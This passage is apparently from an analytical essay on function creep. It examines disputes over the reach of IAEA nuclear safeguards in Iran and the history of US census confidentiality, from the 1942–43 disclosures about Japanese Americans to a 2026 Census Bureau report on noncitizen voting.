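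Russia still considers the matter open. At the 2026 NPT review conference, *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* called the State-level approaches "merely an experiment" until the Board receives a comprehensive report and decides on it. The Board had only taken note of the 2013 report. Governments have made the Secretariat explain itself at length, but it is still debatable whether they have agreed to the concept.

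### Weapons design without nuclear material

Engineers can do a lot of work on a warhead with ordinary explosives and a computer model, without touching any uranium. This makes whether the Agency may investigate such work the hardest question about the limits of its purpose.

Joyner thinks that warhead research lies outside the IAEA's mandate under safeguards agreements, because it does not divert nuclear material. In Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013), he points out that the IAEA's Board itself described the purpose of these agreements in 1995 as verifying that states do not divert such material to weapons. The Additional Protocol gives him some support. When states wanted the Agency to look at research that involves no nuclear material, they negotiated a new text, and the research it covers concerns the fuel cycle.

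The case for the Agency is that warhead work may point to hidden material, since a state that tests bomb parts presumably plans to get the uranium from somewhere. In a footnote to the 2014 report, the Secretariat states that it follows up credible indications of weapons-related activities and informs the Board. The United States told the Board in March 2011 that the Agency had legal authority to request Iran's cooperation on such questions, according to Arms Control Wonk (2014). In an earlier exchange with Joyner, Ford adds that Iran was separately required to cooperate with the Agency, which gave inspectors further authority there. Joyner answers that one international organisation cannot enlarge another's powers by fiat. The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington (ISIS, 2012) considered it dangerous to claim, as he did, that the Agency had exceeded its mandate, partly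 because the claim could give an excuse to governments that preferred not to hold Iran to account.

In practice the Agency did investigate. Yukiya Amano, then its Director General, presented the allegations to the Board in November 2011. Western governments applauded, while Russia objected that airing the allegations would make them harder to resolve. Iran supplied enough information for a final assessment only after the 2015 nuclear deal required it to cooperate. In December 2015, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, the Agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. The Agency found that some activities continued after 2003, but it found no credible indications of any after 2009.

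Questions about weapons design fit the purpose of safeguards when they serve as leads to undeclared material. The 2015 assessment went further by reaching a finding about what Iran had been trying to develop, even though there was no missing uranium to explain. This was the closest the inspections have come to a new purpose. Iran had accepted the assessment as part of a deal, though under heavy sanctions, and the Agency did not make such inquiries part of its routine planning. Berdennikov welcomed the Agency's assurance that its analysis of paths to a bomb would concentrate on nuclear material. He also wanted to keep inspectors away from warheads because they might inadvertently spread knowledge of how to make one.

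### Iran's charge that inspection data reached its enemies

On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations, and the next day Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. Around the time of the vote, an Iranian outlet published documents, supposedly taken from Israel, as evidence that IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi had cooperated with the Israelis. One was a request to meet Grossi when he chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states. Another was an email exchange between Israel's ambassador to the IAEA and a man named Ali, who the outlet claimed worked for the IAEA, about a university panel. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, a report that originated in an Israeli newspaper, found no concrete evidence in them. JNS is hardly neutral, but even if both documents are genuine, a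 meeting request and a panel invitation would not show that anyone handed over inspection data.

Iran also makes the much graver accusation that the Agency revealed the identities of nuclear scientists whom assassins later killed. *Iran optužio Grossija za dvostruke standarde i šutnju o bombardovanju nuklearnih postrojenja* ("Iran accused Grossi of double standards and silence about the bombing of nuclear facilities"), from the Iran-linked outlet ABNA, repeats the charge without evidence. In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Grossi was passing information to Iran's enemies. *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries*, from the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, contains no example of such information.

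An Iranian complaint from March 2026 is easier to check. Grossi had said in Washington that the Agency did not know the status of a new enrichment facility in an underground complex at Isfahan, and that inspectors had not yet visited it, according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*. Iran's mission called his remarks about locations an unauthorised disclosure of safeguards information, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams Grossi's remarks as violation of safeguards deal*. Grossi did mention the site in public, but Isfahan had already been attacked in June 2025, so his remark is unlikely to have alerted an attacker to its importance.

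Grossi reportedly responded to the document affair by saying that the stolen material probably concerned Soreq, an Israeli research centre under the Agency's oversight. This may explain where the documents came from, but it does not settle whether anyone passed on Iranian data. The Agency, for its part, claimed in a confidential report of 31 May 2025 to have "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents. Iran called the claim slanderous and complained that the Agency had offered no proof, according to Iran Front Page's *IAEA Says Iran Obtaining Agency's Documents Is 'bad', Shows Poor Collaboration*.

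The Agency sent that report to its member states, including the United States and Israel, so neither country needed a spy to get it. Reuters also saw it. Iranian officials have asserted that Agency staff also handed over scientists' names or secret locations, but the published documents do not support this.

Iran also objects that Israel used the Agency's reports to justify its attacks. Grossi told CNN six days into the war that the Agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. As with the aid database in Syria, the inspected party can be harmed even if the regime keeps to its purpose, because governments decide what to do with its findings.

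### Inspections in Iran since the 2025 war

After the June 2025 attacks, Iran barred inspectors from the bombed sites. *Iran's Deal With UN Nuclear Watchdog Not Enough To Halt Snapback* (2025) reports that Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on 9 September on practical steps for resuming inspections. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution demanding information and access "without delay", according to Radio Farda. In a note published by Mehr News Agency's Arabic service, Iran's mission blames this resolution and the European pressure behind it for ending the September arrangement, and argues that Iran's safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime.

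A second war began on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power plant, and in September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council. On 13 November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, the Agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. The main worry is about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Measured in the Agency's significant quantities, that is

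$$\frac{440 \times 0.60}{25} \approx 10.6$$

or enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. Iran's mission insists that the Agency has every gram on record, but inspectors have not been able to verify the highly enriched stockpile for about eighteen months. At the Board's November meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded immediate cooperation. Iran, Russia and China replied that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

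### Reach, purpose and leakage

As of November 2026, nuclear safeguards have kept their stated purpose, but their reach has grown enormously, from declared material to whole nuclear industries. Most of that growth is not function creep, because states agreed to it individually or governments debated it on the Board. The early years of the State-level concept are the doubtful case, because the Secretariat was changing how it used its discretion before most governments understood what it was doing.

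It is harder to say how well the secrecy rules have worked. Iran's enemies had strong reasons to want its site plans, so a proven record without leaks would be strong evidence for the rules. The allegation that information leaked beyond the reports that member states receive remains unproven, but this counts only a little in the Agency's favour, because such a leak would be hard to detect. The Danish police took their burglary cases to court, where anyone could notice that the DNA database had a new use. An intelligence service with an inspector's notes would keep quiet about them, and its government's air strikes would look much like strikes planned from satellite images.

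## Laws that forbid any non-statistical use of census answers

Draft officials, tax collectors, the police and intelligence agencies have all wanted to read census answers, and many asked in writing. Those written requests make the secrecy of the census easier to judge than the secrecy of nuclear inspections, where a leak would leave hardly any trace. The record is unusually well documented in the United States, where the Census Bureau counts the whole population every ten years and surveys households and businesses in between. American law lets the Bureau use the answers only for statistics and forbids it to release them in identifiable form. Statisticians call this kind of rule statistical confidentiality.

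### What Title 13 forbids

Section 9 of Title 13 of the United States Code allows officials to use census answers only for the statistical purposes for which people supplied them. Officials may not publish anything that could identify a particular person or business, or let anyone except sworn staff look at the individual forms. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) explains that "statistical" means describing, estimating or analysing the characteristics of groups without identifying their members. The Bureau may therefore publish the number of plumbers in Ohio, but it may not give a licensing board their names. Section 9 also bars anyone from using a census report as evidence, or for any other purpose in a legal proceeding, without the consent of the person or firm that filed it.

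Section 8 lets the Bureau give people copies of their own answers and prepare special tables for outsiders, but nobody may use this information to the detriment of the people it concerns, except to prosecute violations of the Census Act itself. Under section 214, a sworn employee who wrongfully discloses an answer faces up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine, though a general sentencing law may raise the fine much further. The oath binds for life, so these penalties still apply after employees leave the Bureau.

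The Bureau's "sworn staff" can include temporary workers from other federal agencies, state governments and private organisations, provided they swear to secrecy. Academic researchers can also work with microdata, the records of individual people and firms, at secure centres around the country. They first need an approved project, a background investigation and fingerprinting, and the application usually takes 12 to 24 weeks. In principle, a police department's statistician could take the oath, but he would commit a crime if he gave his colleagues a name from the records.

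Most of the exceptions Congress has written into the law serve other statistical work, such as sharing business data with the agencies that calculate national income and employment, or farm data with the Department of Agriculture for its own census. The secrecy of the population census also ends after 72 years, under a 1952 agreement between the Bureau and the National Archives. In 1973 government lawyers advised that a general law on archives allowed release after 50 years, but in 1978 Congress gave the 72-year agreement legal force.

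The ban on publishing identifiable data is technically the hardest part to keep. In a county of two hundred people, a table of residents by age, sex and ancestry can identify somebody without containing any names. For decades the Bureau dealt with this partly by adding small random errors to its tables. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned the practice, according to NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The Bureau must still keep people anonymous, so it now has to publish coarser tables or none at all.

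### Why data flow in but not out

The Bureau also collects records from other agencies. If a household doesn't answer the census, the Bureau may look for it in the federal housing department's files. Tax authorities may give the Bureau some information from tax returns. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to give the Bureau their records on citizenship, after the Supreme Court blocked him from putting a citizenship question on the census form.

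Once these records arrive, Title 13 covers them just as it covers a census form. According to Truthout's *Confidentiality Laws Limit Trump Administration's Search for Citizenship Data*, Ron Jarmin, the Bureau's deputy director, compared it to a "roach motel", an insect trap. "Data come in identifiable form, and don't come out in identifiable form," he said.

The one-way rule makes sense given what each side could do with the data. When the housing department sends the Bureau a tenant's record, the department gains no new power over the tenant, and the Bureau cannot evict him. If the Bureau sent the department his census form, the department might learn about a lodger he had mentioned only because the census was secret. But the rule also lets the Bureau link records from many agencies into files that show more about a person than any of the originals, and these would be very useful to the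 police if the rule ever ended.

### From a promise to a law

The secrecy rule began as a protection for factories. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, trace it to nineteenth-century officials who feared that firms would not answer fully and accurately if their figures could reach competitors, tax collectors or regulators. Early in the twentieth century, monopoly investigators at the Bureau of Corporations asked to see manufacturers' census forms. The Census Bureau was in the same department, and the department's secretary ordered the census director to open the files. The director refused. The statistician Walter Willcox later recalled that the president's cabinet debated the matter and sided with the director. In 1909 Congress wrote the protection of business answers into law.

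Ordinary people got only a promise from President Taft, whose proclamation for the 1910 census said that it had nothing to do with taxes, army service or law enforcement, and that nobody could come to harm by answering. During the First World War, officials argued that the proclamation did not have the force of law. They used the 1910 answers to investigate and prosecute men who had failed to register for the draft. In 1922 the census director admitted in a letter that the Bureau was regularly giving tax officials the ages of children, to help them enforce a tax on businesses that used child labour.

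Congress extended the legal protection to individuals in 1929. A year later the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor asked for the names, addresses and occupations of women living in Rochester, New York. The request seemed harmless, but the Census Bureau refused it, and the Attorney General confirmed its right to do so. Taft's earlier promise had failed its first serious test within a decade. The statute held in this case, even against a sympathetic agency, though it did not face a serious test until later.

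### How the rule fell in 1942

FBI director J. Edgar Hoover complained that the Census Bureau, bound by the 1929 rule, had flatly refused numerous requests about people under investigation, including one about a Japanese American, according to *Discussion*, Anderson and Seltzer's 2006 reply to an article on the ethics of statistical agencies. In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence drafted an amendment to open individual census records to the FBI and to army and navy intelligence. It covered espionage and "other matters relating to the national defense", and let the Attorney General or the service secretaries decide when the public welfare required access.

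William Lane Austin, the census director, led the opposition to the bill. President Roosevelt agreed early in 1940 to drop it, because it would have discouraged people from answering that year's census and because there was an election in the autumn. People then answered the census under the existing promise of confidentiality.

After Roosevelt won the election, his administration forced Austin to retire. The new director, J.C. Capt, had handled political patronage appointments for the 1940 census. Within days of taking office, he was working on a new bill to let defence agencies use individual answers. The Senate passed it in August 1941, but a suspicious House committee did not advance it.

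On 11 December 1941, four days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Capt reminded the Secretary of Commerce that the rule still bound the Bureau and proposed an executive order to get around it. The proposal failed. The director of the budget then refused to include the repeal in the administration's draft of the Second War Powers Act, so Capt arranged for the department to propose it directly to a House committee in February 1942. *The New York Times* reported at the time that officials wanted the data for "mopping up" people who had eluded the evacuation of Japanese Americans from the coast. The act became law on 27 March.

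Section 1402 allowed the Secretary of Commerce to give any government agency any record "now or hereafter in the possession" of his department, if the head of the agency requested it in writing for the conduct of the war. The word "now" meant that the section covered answers people had already given in the 1940 census.

Congress adopted the change by its normal procedure, and a national newspaper described its target before the vote, so this was formally an agreed second use rather than function creep. But the Japanese immigrants whom officials had in mind could not vote because American law then barred them from becoming citizens, and nobody could withdraw answers they had given two years earlier.

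Agencies soon stretched the new exception. In the first three months, they made at least 31 requests for business data. In February 1943 the Treasury's War Savings Staff asked for lists of department stores, hat shops and furniture dealers so that it could mail them posters advertising war bonds. The Commerce Department replied that the law required the Treasury Secretary's signature, but that it was already sending the lists "to avoid delays". The signed letter arrived almost three weeks later. The posters were harmless, but within a year of the repeal officials were counting advertising as part of "the conduct of the war" and treating the one formal check on requests as paperwork to complete afterwards.

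### The list of 1943

On 4 August 1943 Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury Secretary, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. His department's Secret Service was investigating threats against the president. The Census Bureau supplied the information within seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. Seltzer took the speed as a sign that agencies had obtained information this way before. The threat was 17 months old. A man on a train to an internment camp had told another passenger that they ought to have the "guts" to kill Roosevelt, and by the time of the request the man was in a mental hospital with schizophrenia.

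The list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data*. The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* reported that the people on it had employers as different as the Library of Congress and the Japanese army. The final name in one section belonged to a young American citizen who worked at the Census Bureau. Anderson and Seltzer, who found the documents, speculate that his colleagues had considered leaving him off.

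Nobody has established whether the Secret Service watched any of these people. Anderson and Seltzer found no sign that the Bureau released such names for other parts of the country, although its tables by city block, similar to those it published, had already helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. They also found references to five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, none of them about Japanese Americans. According to Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, the Bureau also gave the FBI information from the 1940 census about other people. All of this was legal while section 1402 was in force.

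The Bureau denied for decades that it had released names, until the two researchers presented their evidence in March 2007. They had found nothing about the request in the Bureau's files and relied on copies kept elsewhere in the Commerce Department and in Roosevelt's presidential library. Charles Louis Kincannon, a former head of the Bureau, accused them in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* (2009) of mistaking a disorganised archive for a conspiracy. He had a reputation to defend, but archives do lose records. Either way, it took more than sixty years to prove a disclosure that was legal and fully documented. An illegal one would be harder to find, so the lack of any proven breach since the war is weaker evidence of compliance than it may seem.

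### The rule after 1947

Congress let section 1402 lapse at the end of March 1947, and the 1929 rule applied again. Agencies that had got used to the data kept asking for it. When the Munitions Board wanted figures on individual manufacturers later that year, government lawyers decided that the Bureau would first need a waiver from each firm.

Some of the best evidence that the statute mattered comes from the 1950s, when investigators put similar pressure on two agencies with different legal protection. One was the Bureau of Mines, which collected production figures from oil companies on forms that promised confidentiality, but had no statute like Title 13 behind that promise. The Justice Department was investigating the companies for price-fixing and claimed access under the Federal Reports Act, a general 1942 law on sharing data between agencies. The bureau's director protested that companies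 would stop cooperating, but his superiors overruled him in 1957. By the end of 1958 the officials who coordinated federal statistics had also given up, and one of them wrote to his boss that "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better."

The Census Bureau could refuse other agencies' requests for completed census forms. Ed Goldfield, one of its assistant directors, later recalled that staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which investigated monopolies, had asked him for manufacturers' forms. He told them to check with their lawyers, who agreed with him that he could not hand the forms over. Goldfield then suggested that the staff copy a blank census form, put the Commission's name on it and send it to the companies themselves. They disliked the idea. They thought companies had answered the census truthfully because it was secret, and would be more careful with a regulator.

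So the Commission ordered several firms to hand over their own copies of the form, which the Bureau had encouraged them to keep in case of questions. The St. Regis Paper Company refused, risking a fine of $100 a day. In *St. Regis Paper v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not protect copies in a company's own files. Congress ended the practice a year later by making such copies immune from legal process. In 1976 it also removed most of the remaining wording that allowed the release of individual answers, as Anderson pointed out in a later article.

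In 1980, FBI agents arrived at the census office in Colorado Springs with a warrant to seize documents. By the Census Bureau's own account, a census worker held them off until her superiors resolved the matter with the FBI, and no confidential answers were released. Enforcement of a confidentiality rule can briefly depend on one such employee. In 1941, by contrast, the government had replaced the Census Bureau's director.

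The next challenge came from local governments that believed the 1980 census had missed some of their residents and sued for the Bureau's address lists to try to prove it. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled against them, reading sections 8 and 9 as a bar on "all disclosure of raw census data" about individuals. This strict reading blocks good uses as well as bad ones, since the local governments wanted a more accurate count, a goal close to the purpose of the census itself.

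Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI seek court orders for "any tangible things" in terrorism and intelligence investigations, a phrase that literally covers completed census forms. The Commerce Department asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether it would have to obey such an order. The office's *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010) concluded that nothing in the act could force the Secretary of Commerce to disclose protected answers.

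The opinion rests on a way of reading statutes that the executive branch had followed since 1944. That year, the Acting Attorney General considered a law that put the national archivist in charge of all government records and repealed every inconsistent statute. He decided that even this law was not clear enough to lift the secrecy of the census. In 1999, the Office of Legal Counsel applied the same presumption to a law that barred officials from restricting the exchange of information about immigration status. The Patriot Act did not mention the census, so its general wording could not override Title 13.

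Even the FBI agreed with the Commerce Department this time, but the Justice Department's National Security Division argued that a court order under section 215 might reach census answers. The opinion covers only records that the Commerce Department holds, and doesn't address copies held elsewhere or anything the government intercepts in transit. It became public only after EFF, a digital-rights group, had fought a freedom-of-information lawsuit for four years. Since the opinion is the executive branch's own advice, a later administration could try to change it. Talking Points Memo's *Newly Released DOJ Email Prompts Questions About Census Confidentiality* reported that a Justice Department email that surfaced during the dispute over the citizenship question made some people wonder whether that could happen.

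In 2025 DOGE, a team set up by Elon Musk under President Trump, sought access to personal records across the government, including tax and Social Security files. The lawsuits that followed did not implicate the Census Bureau, according to NPR's *How DOGE's push to amass data could hurt the reliability of future U.S. statistics* (2025), but the Bureau's interviewers said people had begun to mention Musk when refusing to answer. Other recent disputes concern the statistics themselves, such as the one over the Bureau's August 2026 report on voting by non-citizens, which NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) called highly unusual.

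### Who can overrule the legislature

Section 508 of the Patriot Act shows how easily Congress could have opened census answers to investigators. It allowed senior Justice Department officials to apply for a court order giving them confidential education records held by the Department of Education, including individual survey data, if they needed the records for a terrorism case. Nobody else had to be present when they applied. The section explicitly overrode the existing secrecy rules, and Congress re-enacted a similar power in 2002. These changes weakened the protection of people who had answered education surveys under a promise of confidentiality, but did not affect the protection of census answers.

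Education surveys are no easier to abuse than census forms, so the kind of data does not explain the difference. The legal advisers found no mention of census records in the congressional debates on the original Patriot Act. Title 13 thus survived 2001 without a repeal attempt in Congress, which is fairly weak evidence that it could withstand one. Congress has considered a wartime repeal only once, after Pearl Harbor, and it removed the rule within four months of the attack.

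In West Germany, the constitution set a limit that parliament could not remove with an ordinary law. The law for a census planned for 1983 stated two purposes. The census would produce statistics and let municipalities compare the answers with their population registers, in which residents must record their addresses, and correct the registers. The law forbade officials to use what they learned from the comparison against the person who had answered. Many Germans were not reassured and threatened a boycott.

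In December 1983 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the comparison of census answers with the registers. It held that people have a right to decide on the disclosure and use of their personal data, which it called informational self-determination. The state may limit this right, but only under a clear law that lets people see what will happen to their data. People who filled in a census form could not tell what a registry office would do with their answers, and the ban on using the answers against them did not remove that uncertainty. The court accepted the census itself, and the government held it in 1987 under a new law.

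Correcting the registers would have been an agreed second use under the definitions applied to the water sensors, because Parliament had proposed it openly and voted for it. The German court still stopped it, whereas no American court intervened in 1942. But the German judges were dealing with address records in peacetime. The American federal courts also had a constitution to apply during the Second World War, and they upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

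## When individual answers stay secret but the statistics serve another purpose

A census office can keep every individual record secret and still have its data used for something other than statistics. Title 13 prohibits the Census Bureau from giving a soldier somebody's census form, but it does much less to prevent the Bureau from giving him a table. Publishing tables is the Bureau's job, and although a table of ancestry by city block names nobody, a stranger could use it to work out which streets to search.

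Suppose a city has 1,000 blocks, and nine tenths of a minority live in 40 of them. Police with the table can find 90% of these people by searching 4% of the blocks instead of the whole city. The small random errors that the Bureau long added to its counts would hardly hinder them, because a block where 50 members of the group live stands out just as clearly when the table shows 48.

Anderson and Seltzer, who found the 1943 list of Japanese Americans, call tables like this "meso data". These tables cover areas small enough for someone to locate and target a vulnerable group, whereas "macro data" show totals for large areas. They complain that confidentiality law protects microdata and treats all tables as harmless. The ban on using answers to people's detriment, already in the 1929 law, is broader and, read literally, covers tables as well as forms.

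### The removals of 1942

In early 1942 the Census Bureau could not yet legally give the army the names of Japanese Americans, but it did supply figures from the 1940 census on people of "Japanese race", including some for single city blocks. The army used the figures to remove Japanese Americans from their homes on the West Coast.

Capt, the census director, told his advisory committee in January that the law required him to keep individual information confidential. But he added that if the defence authorities wanted the names of missing Japanese Americans, he would give them further means of checking individuals. On 21 March, six days before Congress lifted the secrecy rule, he telegraphed Calvert Dedrick, the statistician helping the army, and urged him not to be "hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices". He also reminded Dedrick that the Bureau should get public credit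 for its work.

Anderson and Seltzer were answering an article by Hermann Habermann on the ethics of statistical agencies. Habermann argued that the government at the time saw the removals as the common good. He also pointed out that official statistics always help some people and harm others, since governments use them to make decisions. Anderson and Seltzer accept this for ordinary uses, such as a formula for distributing money. But they think that finding people of one ancestry to expel them turned the census into a "military-investigative surveillance system". They add that even J. Edgar Hoover thought nobody had made the security case for mass removal. A federal commission later found that military necessity had not justified it.

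In 1942 the census clearly failed the test for staying narrow. Its law limited the answers to statistical purposes, but the army wanted them for something else and the director was eager to help. Congress voted that March to open individual records, but nobody had voted on the tables, because the Bureau had never needed permission to make one. This is close to Koops's definition of function creep. Because the Bureau routinely prepared tables for other agencies, it was easier to overlook what the army would do with this one.

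### Arab Americans and airport signs

In 2003 the Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security tables showing where Arab Americans lived, based on the 2000 census. The tables broke the data down by five-digit postal code and distinguished people's primary and secondary ancestry. When the public found out in 2004, critics immediately compared them with the 1942 tables.

Homeland Security said it needed the data to decide which languages to use on airport signs. Anderson and Seltzer call this "patently absurd", and it is hard to believe, because many Americans of Lebanese descent speak only English and most people who need directions in an airport do not live nearby.

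But the department's bad excuse does not establish its real purpose, and the published evidence does not show what it did with the tables. A postal code often covers thousands of people, so the tables would have been more useful for choosing neighbourhoods to watch than for finding individuals. The Bureau kept the answers secret, but it is unknown whether it also kept them to their original purpose, so function creep is suspected here but not proven. A law that protects only individual records gives the Bureau little reason to ask why a customer wants a table.

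### How the Bureau counted noncitizen voters

On 18 August 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau went further and did the controversial analysis itself. Its seven-page report, *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* (2026), uses federal records and a commercial voter file. The voter file, from the firm Data-Clear, combines the states' voter rolls with a record of who voted. The Bureau's matching system gives each person an anonymous key, which is supposed to be the same in every file. Analysts can then check whether a voter's key also appears in records indicating that the voter was not a citizen at the time of the election.

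The Bureau used this method to count over 128 million voter records as belonging to citizens and over 24,000 to noncitizens, with "high confidence" in both figures. It said another 32 million records were still to be analysed. These figures add up to the roughly 160 million ballots that Americans cast, but the voter file covers only 146.7 million of them. So about 13 million of the "records" still to be analysed seem to be ballots that are not in the file.

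According to a footnote, the analysts had no access to names or other identifying information. The Bureau also reviewed the report for confidentiality and rounded its counts to protect the people it was accusing, as a group, of a crime. The report lists 4,300 alleged noncitizen voters in California and gives "N < 15" for Wyoming instead of an exact small number.

President Trump announced that the report "proves that over 24,000 Noncitizens voted illegally" and that he had won the 2020 election. Even if every match is correct, the report does not support his claim that he won. Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes, and the Bureau counted 400 noncitizen voters there.

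### Why the matches may be wrong

The alleged noncitizens are about 0.019% of the records that the Bureau classified, so a very small error rate could account for all of them. Suppose the system links one voter in 500 to the wrong person, and one in ten of those wrong people is on record as a noncitizen. Among 128 million voters, all of them citizens, it would find

$$128{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{500} \times \frac{1}{10} = 25{,}600$$

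noncitizens. These error rates are invented, but the Bureau did not give any real ones with its results. Richer (2026), in *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*, quotes the law professor Justin Levitt, who looked at a paper on false matches that the Bureau cites. Most of the error rates in it are above 0.019%, although they come from other contexts.

The voter file did not include Social Security numbers, the most useful detail for telling apart people with the same name. Even a correct match can mislead if the citizenship record is out of date. Gabriel Sterling, of the Georgia secretary of state's office, points out that children can become citizens automatically when their parents do, without getting a certificate.

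Earlier attempts give reason for caution. After the 2020 election, a private firm used a similar method and alleged 34,278 problems with an Arizona county's voter records. The county, whose response Richer oversaw, agreed with the firm on 37. In Georgia, a state review found about 430 people who had voted at some point in the past thirty years and might not be citizens, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The hunt for noncitizen voters in Georgia yields few results* (2026). The Bureau claims to have found almost as many in a single election. Some noncitizens do vote, so the Bureau's 24,000 are unlikely to all be mistakes, but nobody can tell from the published report how many are.

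### Who did the work, and with what data

The report names no author, which is unusual for the Bureau. An unnamed Bureau employee told NPR (*Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting*, 2026) that career civil servants had not done the analysis and that the team included people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. House Oversight Democrats (2026), who are Trump's political opponents but cite information from inside the Bureau, say that at least six people with ties to the institute joined a larger Bureau project on the quality of census data.

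Under Title 13, the oath forbids outsiders from revealing a voter's name, but it does not stop them from using the data to investigate a political question.

The voter file is the clearest evidence of function creep. The Bureau bought it under a 2024 contract to improve how it collects survey and census data, partly to deal with households that do not answer the 2030 census. It later used the file to look for noncitizens who had voted illegally. Carolyn Carlson, Data-Clear's president, was surprised to see her firm named in the report. When NPR asked whether anything had indicated that the Bureau would look for noncitizen voters, she replied, "It is not in the 2024 documentation."

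Ron Jarmin's "roach motel," in which individual answers enter the Census Bureau but do not leave, worked as he had described it. However, it cannot prevent function creep when the new use takes place inside the Bureau.

### Is this what a statistical agency is for?

The report can reasonably be defended. Americans argue about how many noncitizens vote, and the Bureau can link records that hardly anyone else can. It published totals and, as far as anyone knows, gave no names to prosecutors. A statistical agency that avoided every question a politician might exploit would have little left to publish, and these findings do not help Trump much anyway, since 24,000 votes among 128 million suggest that noncitizen voting is very rare.

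The U.S. Census Bureau also claims legal authority under section 101 of Title 13, which goes back to a 1902 act and covers statistics on crime. House Oversight Democrats reply that the section allows the Bureau to collect such information through the ten-year census, but not to merge outside files and draw conclusions from them. They don't address a 1931 act that the Bureau also cites. If the Bureau's reading is right, its founding purpose was broad enough to include studies like this one, and Bits of Freedom's warning about "inverted function creep" applies to old laws as well as new systems.

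The American Statistical Association (2026) called on the Bureau to renounce the work, which it considers "non-statistical" and far outside the Bureau's mission. It cites Title 13's rule on the purposes for which people supply information, and a more recent law, signed by Trump, that requires statistical agencies to protect the "exclusive statistical use" of responses. *Dissecting the "Beginning Analysis" of Noncitizen Voting*, from Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute, makes a similar complaint about using carefully negotiated government data for political gain.

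A count of noncitizen voters is as statistical, by the usual definition, as a count of plumbers, so the association goes too far if it means that no count of illegal votes can be statistical. Its objection is stronger when it concerns the purpose for which people and agencies supplied the data. If the Bureau had announced the study, asked its suppliers, named the authors and published the error rates, the study would at least have been an agreed second use. Instead, the people with reasons to object found out when the report appeared, so the new use of the voter file was function creep, even if the Bureau may lawfully publish statistics on crime.

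### Georgia asks for the names

Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, tried to investigate the allegation. In August he wrote to George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, and asked for "all the identifying information" on the 400 alleged noncitizens in his state. In September his office still described this as a request. As of December 2026, no answer from the Bureau appears to be public.

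Title 13 gives Cook good grounds to refuse to send the names. Sending them would turn records held for statistics into leads in a criminal investigation. But without the names, Georgia can neither prosecute the 400 people nor show that they are citizens. Secrecy protects these voters from the state, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the Bureau's figure. To allow a check, the Bureau could let independent researchers take the oath, repeat the matching inside the Bureau, and publish the error rates without any names.

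Richer asked in August whether the Bureau would refer its findings to law enforcement, and there is no public sign that it has. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* that by mid-November federal prosecutors had charged dozens of people with voting or registering illegally, but does not connect the charges to Bureau data. The night before the midterm elections, a federal judge ruled that the Justice Department and Homeland Security had no authority to distribute lists of supposed noncitizens to election officials. Because the ruling restricts lists of people, it would not obviously stop the Bureau from publishing another table.

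### Safeguards the Commerce Department can change

The day after the report came out, the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy without announcing it. NPR found that the new version no longer banned officials from suppressing, delaying or altering scientific findings for political purposes. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded an explanation by 7 October, according to NPR's *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference* (2026). The department had defended its June ban on adding random errors to the tables as a way to "maintain public confidence", NPR reported. Only Congress can repeal the secrecy of a census form, but the department that oversees the Bureau can change the rules on political interference and on how detailed a table may be without a vote in Congress.

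In September the administration proposed that the 2030 census stop collecting data on race and ethnicity. In draft replies to public comments, which later leaked, the Census Bureau defends the proposal by citing the internment of Japanese Americans and the surveillance of Arab Americans after 2001. The Bureau argues that a government might again use such data against a disfavoured group, according to Talking Points Memo's *The Census Bureau's Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes*.

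The Bureau's argument is sound on this point, since nobody can make a table from a question the census never asked. But people also use the answers to prove discrimination, and Meeta Anand of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called the plan "a backdoor way of defanging civil rights laws." The Bureau had shown no such caution about citizenship in August, when it published a breakdown of its alleged noncitizen voters by state and country of birth.

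## Inspection instruments that reveal only the answer they were built to give

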